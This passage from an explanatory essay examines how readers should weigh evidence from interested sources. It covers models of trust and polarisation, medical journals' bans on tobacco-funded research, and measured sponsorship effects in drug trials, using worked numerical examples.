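In a later paper, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor gave the scientists two unrelated questions and let them base their trust on both. The difference *d* became the straight-line distance between two scientists' positions on a square whose axes are their credences on the two questions. Two scientists who agree exactly about genetically modified crops but are certain of opposite views about vaccines are 1 apart. If *m* is 1 or more, neither can persuade the other about crops.

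Factions formed whose members shared beliefs on both questions, although the questions were unrelated. As mistrust grew, fewer people ended up with true beliefs. In the split communities, the share with the false belief rose towards half. Adding a third question increased the largest possible distance between two people's beliefs from 1.41 to 1.73, which allowed greater mistrust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead base trust on the question they agree about most, in which case extra questions could only help.

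They also note that a fixed disagreement in the model could stand for a social identity, such as membership of a political party. Working for a company or a university could be another such identity. If the two groups distrusted each other from the start, they could end up divided on questions in which neither had a stake.

All the evidence in Weatherall and O'Connor's model is unbiased, so ignoring any of it loses information, though mild mistrust can help slightly by keeping a community from settling too quickly. They don't recommend trusting everyone, and they acknowledge that distrust can help when some people spread falsehoods on purpose. In either model, a scientist who hears a surprising report can't tell whether it comes from a biased company or from an honest colleague who knows better, and the right response depends on which it is.

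### Distrust that follows Bayes' rule

O'Connor and Weatherall call their scientists' rule justifiable but do not claim it is fully rational. Noor and Yang (2026) show in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that distrust itself is compatible with Bayes' rule. They also show how it differs from other departures from standard updating.

For a reader who completely trusts an account of how a report came about, only the likelihood ratio matters. If the report becomes ten times less likely both when the claim is true and when it is false, the ratio stays the same, and so should the reader's conclusion. Noor and Yang call this property *Homogeneity* and identify it as the mark of complete trust.

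They illustrate it with text messages asking for money. In a version with invented numbers, a relative asks with probability 0.5 if they need money and 0.05 if they don't, while an acquaintance asks with probability 0.01 if in need and 0.001 if not. Each request has a likelihood ratio of 10. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the sender is a scammer using the account, and that a scammer always asks. The relative's request is still strong evidence of need, with a ratio of 8.5, but the acquaintance's ratio falls to 1.8, because a real acquaintance would hardly ever ask and a scam is therefore a much better explanation of the request.

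Noor and Yang prove that a reader who gives up Homogeneity but keeps their other conditions for Bayesian updating acts as if

probability of report = τ × (probability under the stated process) + (1 − τ) × (probability under a suspected process)

where τ is the reader's initial trust in the stated process. This is the calculation for the honest or selective source, with τ at 0.5. Prominent models of other errors, such as giving all evidence too little weight, keep Homogeneity. An experimenter can therefore look for distrust by making a report rarer without changing its likelihood ratio. People who merely underweight evidence will react as before, whereas people who suspect the source may react differently.

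A surprising result deserves much less suspicion if it would be hard to obtain by selection than if the source could easily manufacture it. Suppose a demanding trial gives a favourable result with probability 0.08 if the drug works and 0.03 if it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is still 2.67. If the reader suspects that the source can produce favourable reports as easily as before, the ratio after allowing for that suspicion drops from 1.59 for the earlier trial to 1.25. But if a selective source has to run five of these demanding trials, it will often have no favourable result to publish, and the ratio rises to 2.46. Noor and Yang's formula keeps the suspected process fixed when the stated one changes, which they acknowledge isn't always plausible.

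Readers who update correctly can still come to trust the sources that agree with them. Suppose two readers think a source is equally likely to be well informed, which would make it right 80% of the time, or guessing. It reports that a drug doesn't work. The believer, who began with a credence of 0.9 that the drug works, lowers their credence that the source is well informed from 0.5 to 0.34. The sceptic, who began at 0.1, raises it to 0.60. If the source then reports that an unrelated drug does work, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for the believer and 2.1 for the sceptic, so their disagreement about the first drug has led them to weigh evidence about the second differently.

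Real people show the same tendency. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected. *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* describes simulated groups of 50 agents that updated their trust along with their beliefs and polarised under a broad range of conditions. It suggests that such agents cannot respond to *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well they are reasoning. For example, when several independent sources disagree with someone, that person has a reason to suspect their own judgement.

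*Knowledge through social networks* describes an alternative, which is to assume that a source the reader has no personal experience with is moderately reliable, for example right two times in three. The believer and the sceptic would then give the report on the unrelated drug the same weight, but they would never learn whether this source was better or worse than average.

### A small bias in the reader

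The believer and the sceptic disagreed about a drug from the start. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that large differences in trust can also arise from a slight bias in how people reason. In their model, people follow the news on a long series of issues without ever learning the truth about any of them. They judge a source by how closely its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased.

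In this model, *accuracy* is correlation with the truth, which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a useless one. *Slant* is correlation with a political direction, say the conservative one. A source's reports can match a reader's reasoning because both track the truth, or because both lean the same way. The reader attributes the whole match to the truth, and in the long run arrives at

trust = source's accuracy + (reader's bias × source's slant) / reader's accuracy

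A small bias can have a large effect because the formula divides by the reader's accuracy. People who know they are poor judges of global warming expect even an excellent source to match their own conclusions only weakly. So they take a weak match as a sign of an excellent source, although a slight shared bias would produce the same match. The table applies the formula to a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 and a conservative source with an accuracy of 0.2 and a slant of 0.8.

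| Reader's bias | Reader's accuracy | Trust in the neutral source | Trust in the conservative source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.08, conservative | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.08, conservative | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.08, liberal | 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.44 |

A bias of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a reader's reasoning. Yet the poorly informed conservative reader comes to trust the slanted source more than one three times as accurate, while the liberal reader comes to treat the slanted source's reports as evidence for the opposite of what they state.

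If readers also know where each party stands on the issues, they come to see a neutral source as slanted against them. Readers who are unsure of their own accuracy may instead become overconfident, because if they rule out bias, only high accuracy can explain why their reasoning matches the sources so well. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that readers who see every source can disagree as much as those who see only their favourite, or even more. This disagreement disappears when all the available sources are unbiased.

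A reader's yardstick can be their own reasoning, a parent, the Bible, scientists or a newspaper, as long as the reader assumes it is unbiased. Readers could never find out whom to trust without such a yardstick, but if it is in fact unbiased, they eventually learn every source's true accuracy, however noisy the yardstick is. It is therefore safer to judge a company by a crude test it can't influence than by an expert opinion it has helped to shape.

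### Checks that don't depend on the reader's opinion

Once the believer and the sceptic learn whether the drug works, they should again agree on how much to trust the source, whatever they believed beforehand. If the drug doesn't work, as the source said, both should put their trust in it at 0.62. If the drug does work, both should put it at 0.29. This makes checked predictions a safer basis for trust than agreement with one's prior beliefs.

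They are less informative when the source chooses what to predict. The next table uses the earlier example of a source that may be honest or selective, and shows how different kinds of evidence affect the credence that it is honest.

| What the reader learns | Credence that the source is honest |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| The source reports a favourable study | 0.38 |
| The drug then proves to work | 0.44 |
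| The drug then proves useless | 0.27 |
| The source reports an unfavourable study | 1.00 |

Even after the drug proves to work, the reader should trust the source less than at the start. A selective source nearly always has something good to publish about a drug that works, so one correct favourable report doesn't distinguish it from an honest source. A long record is more informative, because 73% of drugs with a favourable report will work if the source is honest and 55% if it is selective. To see this difference, the reader needs to count all the source's reports, including the ones that turned out wrong.

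Suppose an independent team repeats the favourable study and will publish the result whatever it is. If the result is favourable again, the reader's credence in the drug rises from 0.61 to 0.81, but their credence that the source is honest rises only from 0.38 to 0.41. If the replication fails, these credences fall to 0.31 and 0.32. The reader therefore learns much more about the drug than about its maker from a single replication. Only a series of failed replications would show that the source is selective, but in the meantime the reader can rely on the replications themselves.

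Finding an error also doesn't show why the source was wrong. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* infers a source's bias and expertise separately, because a source can be knowledgeable but biased, or impartial but ignorant. A reader who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it, whereas an uninformed source deserves less weight on everything.

Schulz and colleagues tested how well people learn these differences. Participants decided whether a blue or a green policy was better, with help from panels of five experts. Some panels were helpful, some voted at random, some tended to back the wrong policy, and some favoured blue. Participants started out assuming that a panel was helpful. When they always found out which policy had been better, they generally learned to tell the panels apart. When the feedback was noisy, they still learned, but they struggled to notice a slant.

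Slant is the fault a reader most needs to detect in an interested source, but doctors often get only noisy feedback about a company's claims. A doctor who gave DES and saw a healthy birth couldn't know whether the drug had helped, and could easily mistake a run of such births for proof of the manufacturers' claims. Randomised trials were needed to show that those claims were wrong.

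## The case for rejecting interested sources, and what rejection costs

Learning from experience which companies to trust can take years, and patients may be harmed in the meantime. A reader could instead refuse all evidence from interested sources. In the five-study example, this reader stays at 0.5 whatever the sponsor publishes. Few people apply such a rule to every interested source, but some medical journals apply it to one industry, and their editors have explained why.

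### Journals that refuse tobacco money

The American Thoracic Society, an association of lung specialists, decided in December 1995 that its journals would no longer publish research paid for by tobacco companies. PLOS Medicine did the same in 2010. Its editorial, *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers*, argued that tobacco, unlike food or medicine, has no possible health benefit, so health research by tobacco companies can't have a health aim and is "essentially advertising". The editors also cited the industry's record of distorting science. And since research funders cover the journal's publication costs, publishing these papers would have meant taking tobacco money.

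The BMJ had long opposed bans on publishing tobacco-funded research, and in 2003 its editor called the idea "antiscience". But in October 2013 the BMJ and three of its sister journals adopted such a ban. In *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry*, Godlee, Malone and colleagues (2014) rejected the usual alternative of disclosing the funding and letting peer reviewers and readers judge the work, because bias and misconduct are often impossible to detect. Tobacco research supports their argument. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, companies' internal documents revealed biased experimental set-ups and protocols that researchers had changed after the fact. Many such documents became public only through lawsuits, so readers of the published papers could hardly have known about these problems.

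Even a referee who finds nothing wrong with a company's paper can't see what the company kept back. Malone (2013), in *Changing Tobacco Control's policy on tobacco industry-funded research*, uses the term "presubmission bias" for companies letting their scientists submit only work likely to help the company.

Careful judgement also takes time and skill that many readers and journals don't have. King (2000), in *Why journals should not publish articles funded by the tobacco industry*, pointed out that leading journals might reject poor studies, but lesser ones often can't. Once a Western newspaper reports a distorted study, media around the world repeat it, including in countries where health workers have few resources to answer it. King, who worked for a British cancer charity, thought a single such study could do enough harm to justify a rule against publishing tobacco-funded research.

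A rule about funders is also harder to get around than a judgement about methods. A company that knows what referees look for can design each study to satisfy them, just as the company in Holman and Bruner's model could keep its exaggerations too small for doctors to notice. Such tactics don't help if the journal considers only who paid for the study.

Finally, a ban removes part of the reward for producing the research. Malone describes a long-term plan by the cigarette maker Philip Morris to restore its reputation, partly by rebuilding ties with respected scientists. A paper in a good journal serves that purpose even if every reader discounts its findings correctly. This is a better argument for a ban than the unreliability of the studies, which readers could deal with by discounting.

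Even a rule that considers only the funder's identity requires someone to investigate who the funder is, because companies can try to hide it. In 2023 BMJ Open retracted a paper after learning that its listed funder received money from a foundation funded by Philip Morris International. BMJ Group's *Tobacco funded research still appearing in top medical journals* describes this case and a 2024 investigation, which found that only eight of 40 leading journals banned tobacco-funded research. The Medical Republic's *Journals’ pages stained with tobacco* adds that the investigators found nearly 900 papers with at least one author linked to a tobacco company, including 27 in 13 journals that had a ban.

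### Whether money differs from other biases

An editor who excludes company research has to explain why scientists' other biases don't matter as much. Marion Nestle, a nutrition researcher at New York University who has criticised food companies' research for years, agrees in *Industry-funded research #4* (2023) that all researchers, herself included, have beliefs they would like to prove. She argues that company money is different because scientists can do research without it, which isn't true of such beliefs.

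That is a reason to want less industry funding, but it doesn't show that the funding distorts results more than researchers' convictions do. Nestle's other argument addresses that comparison. In *How industry influences nutrition science*, an interview with the American consumer group CSPI, she says that people with different intellectual interests are likely to repeat a scientist's study, while industry funding has only one purpose, to sell food.

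Suppose ten laboratories measure a food's effect on cholesterol, and each laboratory's convictions bias its result by about 3 points, up or down, independently of the others. The average of the ten results will typically be off by about 1 point. If a trade association pays for all ten studies and each result is biased 3 points in the association's favor, the average will be off by 3 points, and more studies of the same kind won't reduce the error.

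The difference is a matter of degree. Scientists can share a bias without being paid to, as some cardiologists did about heartbeat measurements, and companies can have opposing interests, as the sugar and egg industries did.

Nestle also says she can often guess from a study's title that the food's manufacturer paid for it and that the result will please them. Trade associations send her offers of money for research "to demonstrate the benefits" of a product. If a reader could predict the result from the funder's name whether or not the food was healthy, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the study would provide almost no evidence. But Nestle says that researchers usually carry out these studies properly, and that the funder's influence shows in the research question and the interpretation. She also says that not all industry funding is bad. Her argument supports a heavy discount,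 and a reader who follows it would still need to check what question each study was designed to answer.

### Whether a ban biases the literature

The BMJ earlier opposed bans on the grounds that they distort the evidence too. In *Publishing research supported by the tobacco industry*, Roberts and Smith (1996) argued that every sponsor has an agenda, and that reviewers of a body of research will reach biased conclusions if journals systematically suppress some of it. In their reply to King, Yamey and Smith called refusal a type of "publication bias". They wanted all company trials registered to stop companies from hiding unwelcome ones. Yamey later changed his mind as evidence of the industry's conduct accumulated, and was one of the PLOS Medicine editors behind the 2010 ban.

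A journal that refuses tobacco money turns away a company's studies whatever they found, so its policy isn't quite comparable to publication bias, in which a sponsor selects studies by their results and hides its failures. If all the independent studies appear, a review of those alone will be less precise, but the ban won't bias it. Adding studies that the company had already selected would mislead a reader who took them at face value.

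A ban can do more damage if the remaining researchers are also biased. *Smoking out Tobacco Industry-Supported Research* (2013), a post on the Journal of Medical Ethics blog, considers whether the BMJ's ban might replace an unpopular bias with a popular one, since a cancer charity might have an agenda too. It concludes that cancer charities have no comparable record of distorting research and that the ban is defensible. Malone answers that Tobacco Control gladly publishes studies showing that anti-smoking programmes fail, which readers can check by looking through the journal.

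Whether a ban helps also depends on the reader. In the earlier example with twenty tests, the face-value reader's credence in the better treatment fell to 0.04, while someone who refused to look would have stayed at 0.5. A journal that bans such material protects face-value readers. But the credence of the reader who knew about the selection rose to 0.94, and the same ban would have deprived that reader of good evidence.

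### What distrust costs a single reader

An original calculation with invented payoffs can estimate what blanket distrust gains and loses. Suppose a treatment is worth 1 to a patient if it works and -1.5 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Using the treatment makes sense only if the reader's credence that it works is above 0.6. The reader starts at 0.5, so without further evidence they don't use it.

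Now a company runs one trial and reports it in full. As before, the result is favourable with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't. A favourable result raises the reader to 0.73, and they use the treatment. On average, acting on the trial is worth

0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.175

A reader who ignores all company trials forgoes this gain.

The selective sponsor of the five-study example publishes a favourable study with probability 0.9997 if the treatment works and 0.832 if it doesn't. Someone who takes the report at face value uses the treatment nearly every time, which on average is worth

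0.5 × 0.9997 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.832 × 1.5 = −0.124

A reader who ignores company trials avoids this loss. Which policy is better therefore depends on how common selective sources are:

| Share of sources that are selective | Taking every report at face value | Blanket distrust | Telling the two kinds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 25% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.131 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0 | 0.088 |
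| 75% | −0.049 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 100% | −0.124 | 0 | 0 |

Distrusting every source works better than taking every source at face value only if more than about 59% of sources are selective. A reader who can tell honest sources from selective ones does better than under either policy, as long as both kinds exist. This reader acts on the honest company's favourable trial but not on the selective company's, because the selective company's trial justifies a credence of only 0.55.

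Some readers know how common selective sources are but can't tell which sources are selective. Their credence after a favourable report falls as the share of selective sources rises, and it drops below 0.6 when that share reaches the same 59%. Beyond that point they should act as if they distrusted all interested sources, although they are still slightly more confident in the treatment than they were before the report.

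The threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a useless treatment does the patient 2 units of harm instead of 1.5, blanket distrust is the better policy once 23% of sources are selective. If it does only 1 unit, acting on even the selective sponsor's report does more good than harm on average. King, who worries about the harm from a single distorted study, is in effect claiming that the harm from a mistake is high.

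The last column of the table leaves out the time and effort of checking a source. If three-quarters of sources are selective, being able to tell which ones are is worth 0.044 per report, and a busy doctor should ignore the reports if searching registries and protocols takes more effort than that gain justifies. If 95% are selective, the gain is less than 0.01. This is the best version of the argument that readers lack time, and it weakens as checking gets easier.

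Rejecting everything from interested sources also means losing the evidence they report against their own interests. Suppose a doctor already prescribes the treatment, with a credence of 0.7 that it works, and the honest company reports an unfavourable trial. The doctor's credence should fall to 0.4 and they should stop prescribing it, but a doctor who ignores all company evidence will continue. Someone who wants a simple rule could instead ignore only companies' favourable results.

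### How much evidence would disappear

Excluding tobacco-funded research removes few papers from most medical journals. PLOS Medicine had never published any. Applying the same rule to drug companies would probably remove many more. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined the 600 most-cited trials from those years. Industry funded 409 of them (68%) at least in part, including 303 that it funded alone. Another 104 had only public funding.

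A rule like the BMJ's, which covers work that an industry funded "wholly or partly", would remove all 409 trials. Some of these are more open than the rest in some ways. Readers could get the full protocol for 92% of the trials funded by industry alone, against 72% of the others. But raw data were already available for only one of those 303 industry trials, and for 15 of the other 297. Siena and colleagues note that companies bring money, expertise and infrastructure to trials, while public funding is limited. Readers who gave up company trials couldn't count on public ones to replace them soon.

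Nutrition research also relies on interested funders. Officers of its research societies told Nestle that they couldn't run their journals and conferences without industry money, according to Times Higher Education's *Corporate sponsorship ‘risks turning food research into a marketing exercise’*. Even rejecting research funded by tobacco companies can exclude a lot of evidence. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, which is highly critical of the industry, says industry-funded work makes up much of the evidence on newer tobacco and nicotine products. Tobacco Reporter's *BAT ‘disappointed’ at BMJ U-turn on tobacco-industry funded research* notes that British American Tobacco had spent heavily on research into products meant to be less harmful. The company's chief scientist called the BMJ's ban disappointing because the journal had previously encouraged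 robust scientific debate. Malone accepts that Tobacco Control may miss useful studies of such products, and says the journal can reconsider once companies take cigarettes off the market.

Taking industry studies of e-cigarettes at face value would also be reckless. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a review of 94 publications, which found that 95% of studies without financial conflicts reported potential harm, compared with 8% of those funded by tobacco companies. Believing all the industry's studies would probably mislead readers badly, but ignoring them leaves readers with less evidence on a question that matters to smokers who want to switch, so somebody needs to obtain the companies' full data.

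### Why sponsors would pay for rigour

The editors want rejection to discourage companies from producing misleading research, but blanket distrust discourages good research just as much.

Suppose a company can choose between the trial described above and a cheaper, weaker one that gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.6 if it doesn't. The company wants doctors to use the treatment, and it reports whatever it finds. As before, the doctors start with a credence of 0.5 that the treatment works and will use it only if their credence rises above 0.6. The numbers are again invented.

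| How doctors respond to a company's favourable trial | Chance of winning them over with the weak trial | With the rigorous trial |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it, whatever its quality | 70% | 55% |
| Believe it as far as its quality warrants | 0% | 55% |
| Ignore it because a company paid | 0% | 0% |

A company has a reason to pay for a rigorous trial only if doctors give it more credit than a weak one. If doctors believe every trial, the company does better with a weak one, because a useless treatment passes it more often. If they ignore every company trial, the money spent on rigour is wasted. The same applies to registering trials and releasing data, which burden the company and don't make its results more credible to people who reject all its work.

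A milder, uniform discount may preserve this incentive. If doctors discounted both trials a little, the rigorous one might still get them past 0.6 while the weak one fell short. The incentive disappears when the discount is so large that neither trial gets them past 0.6.

Real doctors may sometimes come close to this. In the experiment led by Aaron Kesselheim that Drazen's editorial responded to, doctors marked down rigorous and weak company trials alike. MDedge reports a real example that Kesselheim gave, a large, well-designed trial of a new use for a common class of drugs. A leading journal had published it, but many readers thought the results didn't justify changing how they treated patients, and they named industry funding as a key reason. In a passage quoted by Science-Based Medicine, Kesselheim and colleagues suggest that doubts about funding may be less appropriate for well-controlled,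 double-blind randomised trials than for weaker ones, where a conflict of interest can more easily affect the interpretation.

Science can weaken a sponsor's influence without refusing its money. The philosopher David Freeborn, whose work with O'Connor on Coca-Cola came up earlier, suggests distributing industry funds to researchers by lottery. In Northeastern Global News' *Big business uses factual research to mislead the public, Northeastern study finds*, he says this wouldn't solve every problem, but that many areas of science need industrial research and can't simply give it up. A lottery would stop a company from picking the scientists whose methods suit it, but the company could still publicise only the results it liked.

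### When exclusion is reasonable

A reader loses nothing by ignoring a report that couldn't change what they do. With the payoffs used above, one fully reported trial can change a reader's decision only if their credence is between 0.36 and 0.84. Outside that range, no result from the trial would move their credence across the 0.6 threshold. A doctor's credence that smoking causes lung cancer is far outside any such range, so the doctor loses almost nothing by throwing away a tobacco company's paper on the subject. For a new drug that only its maker has tested, nearly every reader's credence is inside the range.

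Exclusion is therefore reasonable when independent evidence is plentiful, when most of what a source releases is selected, and when checking takes more effort than the occasional good study justifies. The case is stronger when a false belief would do great harm, or when an editor is choosing for readers who will take what they read at face value. Cigarette makers' research on the dangers of smoking meets all these conditions, though research from most industries does not meet them all.

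Journals can set separate funding rules for each industry. *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018) bans work funded by tobacco companies and their subsidiaries, but the journal asks researchers with money from e-cigarette makers only to disclose it.

Some reasons for a ban have nothing to do with whether the studies are accurate. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology*, which announces a similar ban in Japan, says that journals with such policies admit that social justice is one reason for them. An editor can reject a company's paper to avoid lending the company respectability, while thinking the paper is probably right. A reader who agrees with the rejection still has to decide how far to believe the paper if it appears elsewhere.

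Wytse van den Bosch, a Dutch lung researcher, received a grant from the drug company Vectura in 2018, and Philip Morris International bought Vectura in 2021. A respiratory journal that bans tobacco-funded research published his study because the grant was older than the purchase. BMJ's *Tobacco industry funding policy*, which the publisher tightened in 2024, typically bans any work that a journal hasn't yet accepted when a tobacco company takes over the funder. That rule makes sense if the aim is to deny the company any credit, but it is too harsh as a judgement about the evidence. The new owner might have influenced whether the results came out, but it can't have influenced the decisions researchers made before the purchase.

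## How much sponsorship changes reported results

The comparison of blanket distrust with face-value updating depended on an invented figure for the share of sources that are selective. Researchers have tried to measure something close to it, the *sponsorship effect*, which is the difference in results between studies paid for by interested funders and studies paid for by other funders on the same question. If the effect disappeared once readers knew how each study was done, they could ignore the funder. If it were large everywhere, giving all company research the same low weight would do little harm.

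### What company-funded studies report

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, is the usual starting point. It covers 75 papers that compared company-funded drug and medical device studies with others. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 company-funded studies would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

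The review also compared the studies' methods on the standard items for rating risk of bias. Company studies did no worse on randomisation, losing track of patients or selective reporting of outcomes, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Scores on these items would not have predicted the gap in results, and Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias the items don't capture. Bero, who had argued for adding funding to Cochrane's tool, was on the team.

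Part of the gap comes from how researchers describe their results. In six papers that checked, conclusions matched results less often in company studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83. Readers can avoid that problem by reading the results instead of the conclusion. The review provides little evidence on harms, because only four papers compared them and the interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93.

Siena and colleagues found that, among the most-cited trials, results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The share was 90% for trials with an available full protocol and 84% for those without, so publishing the protocol made no clear difference. These percentages are probably lower in ordinary trials, since a trial that finds a new treatment works is more likely to be widely cited.

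### Better drugs, weaker trials or missing failures

A ratio of 1.27 isn't enough to determine how much to discount a company's trial, because quite different practices could produce it. With the probabilities from the five-study example (0.8 and 0.3), 55% of public trials are favourable if half the drugs that public funders test work. A ratio of 1.27 then means that 70% of the company's trials are favourable.

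| Why 70% of the company's published trials are favourable | Likelihood ratio of a favourable trial | Credence that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| It tests better drugs, 80% of which work | 2.67 | 0.91 |
| It runs weaker trials, which a useless drug passes 60% of the time | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| It runs one trial per drug and hides nearly half the failures | 2.67 | 0.73 |

In the first case, the reader should be more confident in the company's drug than in a public funder's, for which the figure is 0.73. In the second, the reader should discount the trial heavily. In the third, the reader should not discount a favourable trial, because the company ran only one trial of each drug. But anyone who averages the published trials and concludes that the company's drugs usually work will be misled.

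Companies could produce most of the gap innocently, just by testing better candidates. Suppose a company runs a first trial of every drug, publishes all the results accurately, and drops the drugs that fail. Of those that go on to a second trial, 73% work, so 66% of second trials are favourable. That is 1.21 times the public funders' 55%.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

One way to rule out this explanation is to compare trials of the same drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, looked for pairs of psychiatric treatments that had been compared in trials with different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding. All 17 trials were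 randomised and double-blind.

The method compares the gap between drug and placebo in sponsored trials with the gap in other trials. When the maker of paroxetine sponsored a trial against placebo, 47% of patients on the drug and 31% of those on placebo responded, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without that sponsorship, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 14 points. Patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, so comparing only the patients who took the drug would have exaggerated the effect.

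Oostrom did this for every available pair, using 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment groups. On average, a treatment beat the placebo, or the weakest drug in its trial, by 0.35 standard deviations of the results across treatment groups. Sponsorship by the drug's maker added 0.17 (interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27), about half of that average. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial, where the average likelihood was 39%.

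The same data show that companies choose more effective drugs to test and weaker drugs to test them against. Both practices inflate the difference in a simple comparison of company trials with others, but they can't explain the 0.17, which comes from trials of the same pairs of drugs.

Timing could still matter, because sponsors tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life. A drug that gets approved may have been lucky in its early trials, and its later trials would then show worse results whoever paid for them. Allowing for the time since approval lowers the estimate to 0.14. Weighting each treatment group by its number of patients lowers it to 0.10, which suggests the effect is smaller in large trials.

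The sponsorship effect was larger when every trial of a pair had industry funding (0.25) than when some had no company sponsor (0.16). This would be expected if sponsors push results in their own favour, because replacing a company with its competitor adds an opposite bias as well as removing the original one, which is all that replacing it with a university does. Rival sponsors can therefore correct each other only if readers see both sets of trials.

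This evidence covers only psychiatric drugs, whose benefits doctors measure on rating scales that leave room for judgement. Antidepressants account for most of the effect. For antipsychotics, the estimate was 0.09, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Sponsorship was also not randomly assigned, so sponsored and unsponsored trials comparing the same pair of treatments could differ in ways the data don't record.

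### How much of the effect comes from missing trials

Sponsors could have produced the 0.17 effect by running trials differently or by publishing them selectively. Oostrom found little sign that they ran trials differently. Sponsored and other trials of the same pair were similar in length, dose, number of patients and severity of illness, and adjusting for such features left the estimate at 0.16. Differences in these features predict only 4% of the sponsorship effect, although the interval includes values as high as 45%.

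Trial design can still affect results in ways that are hard to measure. A review without company sponsorship concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort helped with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which made the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and reported that the herb didn't work for major depression. Critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously ill, and that even the herb's keenest supporters didn't recommend it for such patients.

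There is much more evidence of selective publication. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Researchers working on two large meta-analyses had obtained most of these from regulators, registries and companies. A result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by 15 percentage points for sponsored treatment groups and by 3 points for the others, though the true effect for the others could easily be zero.

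This also explains why Lundh and colleagues could find a difference in results but not in methods. Their item on selective reporting covers outcomes that researchers left out of published trials, so unpublished trials have no score.

Missing trials explain more of the sponsorship effect the more of them there are. Adding the 77 known unpublished trials to the sample reduces the effect by 20%. To estimate the rest, Oostrom looked for the results of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found them for 23%, or about one in four. If each known unpublished trial represents four, the effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in the sample represents four, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished trials, it falls by about 90%.

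The last figure relies on an assumption that nobody can check without the missing results. Some of those trials may never have finished, and others may have had ordinary results that nobody got around to writing up. The estimates also have large margins of error. But even the lowest figure shows that part of the sponsorship effect doesn't appear in any published trial, which supports Sterne's view of where the problem lies.

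One in four is worrying for a reader who has only one trial. In the five-study example, if a sponsor ran four studies and published one favourable result, the likelihood ratio would be 1.31 instead of 2.67, and the reader's credence would rise from 0.5 to only 0.57.

### Comparing trials within the same meta-analysis

Psychiatric drugs may be unusual. A broader approach is to take existing meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of similar treatments for the same condition, and compare the company-funded trials in each with the rest. This comparison is looser than Oostrom's but covers far more of medicine. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower one means a bigger benefit. Researchers divide the company trials' odds ratio by that of the other trials to get a *ratio of odds ratios*, which is below 1 if the company trials show larger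 benefits.

Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so they found no clear effect. But the eight studies had asked two different questions, and the researchers had planned in advance to separate them:

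| What the studies compared | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with and without commercial funding | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 |
| Trials with high and low risk that a commercial funder influenced them | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 |

Company funding alone made no detectable difference to reported benefits, but trials in which the funder could have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting exaggerated benefits by about 12%. If that is right, readers should pay more attention to whether the funder could influence the trial than to whether it paid for it. However, the finding comes from comparing two small groups of studies, and Nejstgaard and colleagues say it needs confirming.

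A larger project, Commercial Funding in Trials (COMFIT), should help. Its organisers obtained unpublished data from research teams and built a database of 554 meta-analyses with 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. This estimate comes from the largest contributing study, which supplied about a fifth of the data, and isn't the project's main analysis. The centre that runs COMFIT expected to publish the main results in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*.

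A ratio of 0.90 and the Cochrane review's 1.27 could describe the same trials, although the first seems to show a much smaller effect. A modest exaggeration of a treatment's benefit can make many more trials statistically significant. Suppose 40 in 100 untreated patients have a bad outcome, and independent trials find that treatment reduces this to 30. With a ratio of 0.90, company trials would find a reduction to about 28. If the independent trials were large enough to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, company trials of the same size would have a 68% chance, which is 1.36 times as high. If the independent trials had an 80% chance, the company trials would have a 93% chance, which is 1.17 times as high.

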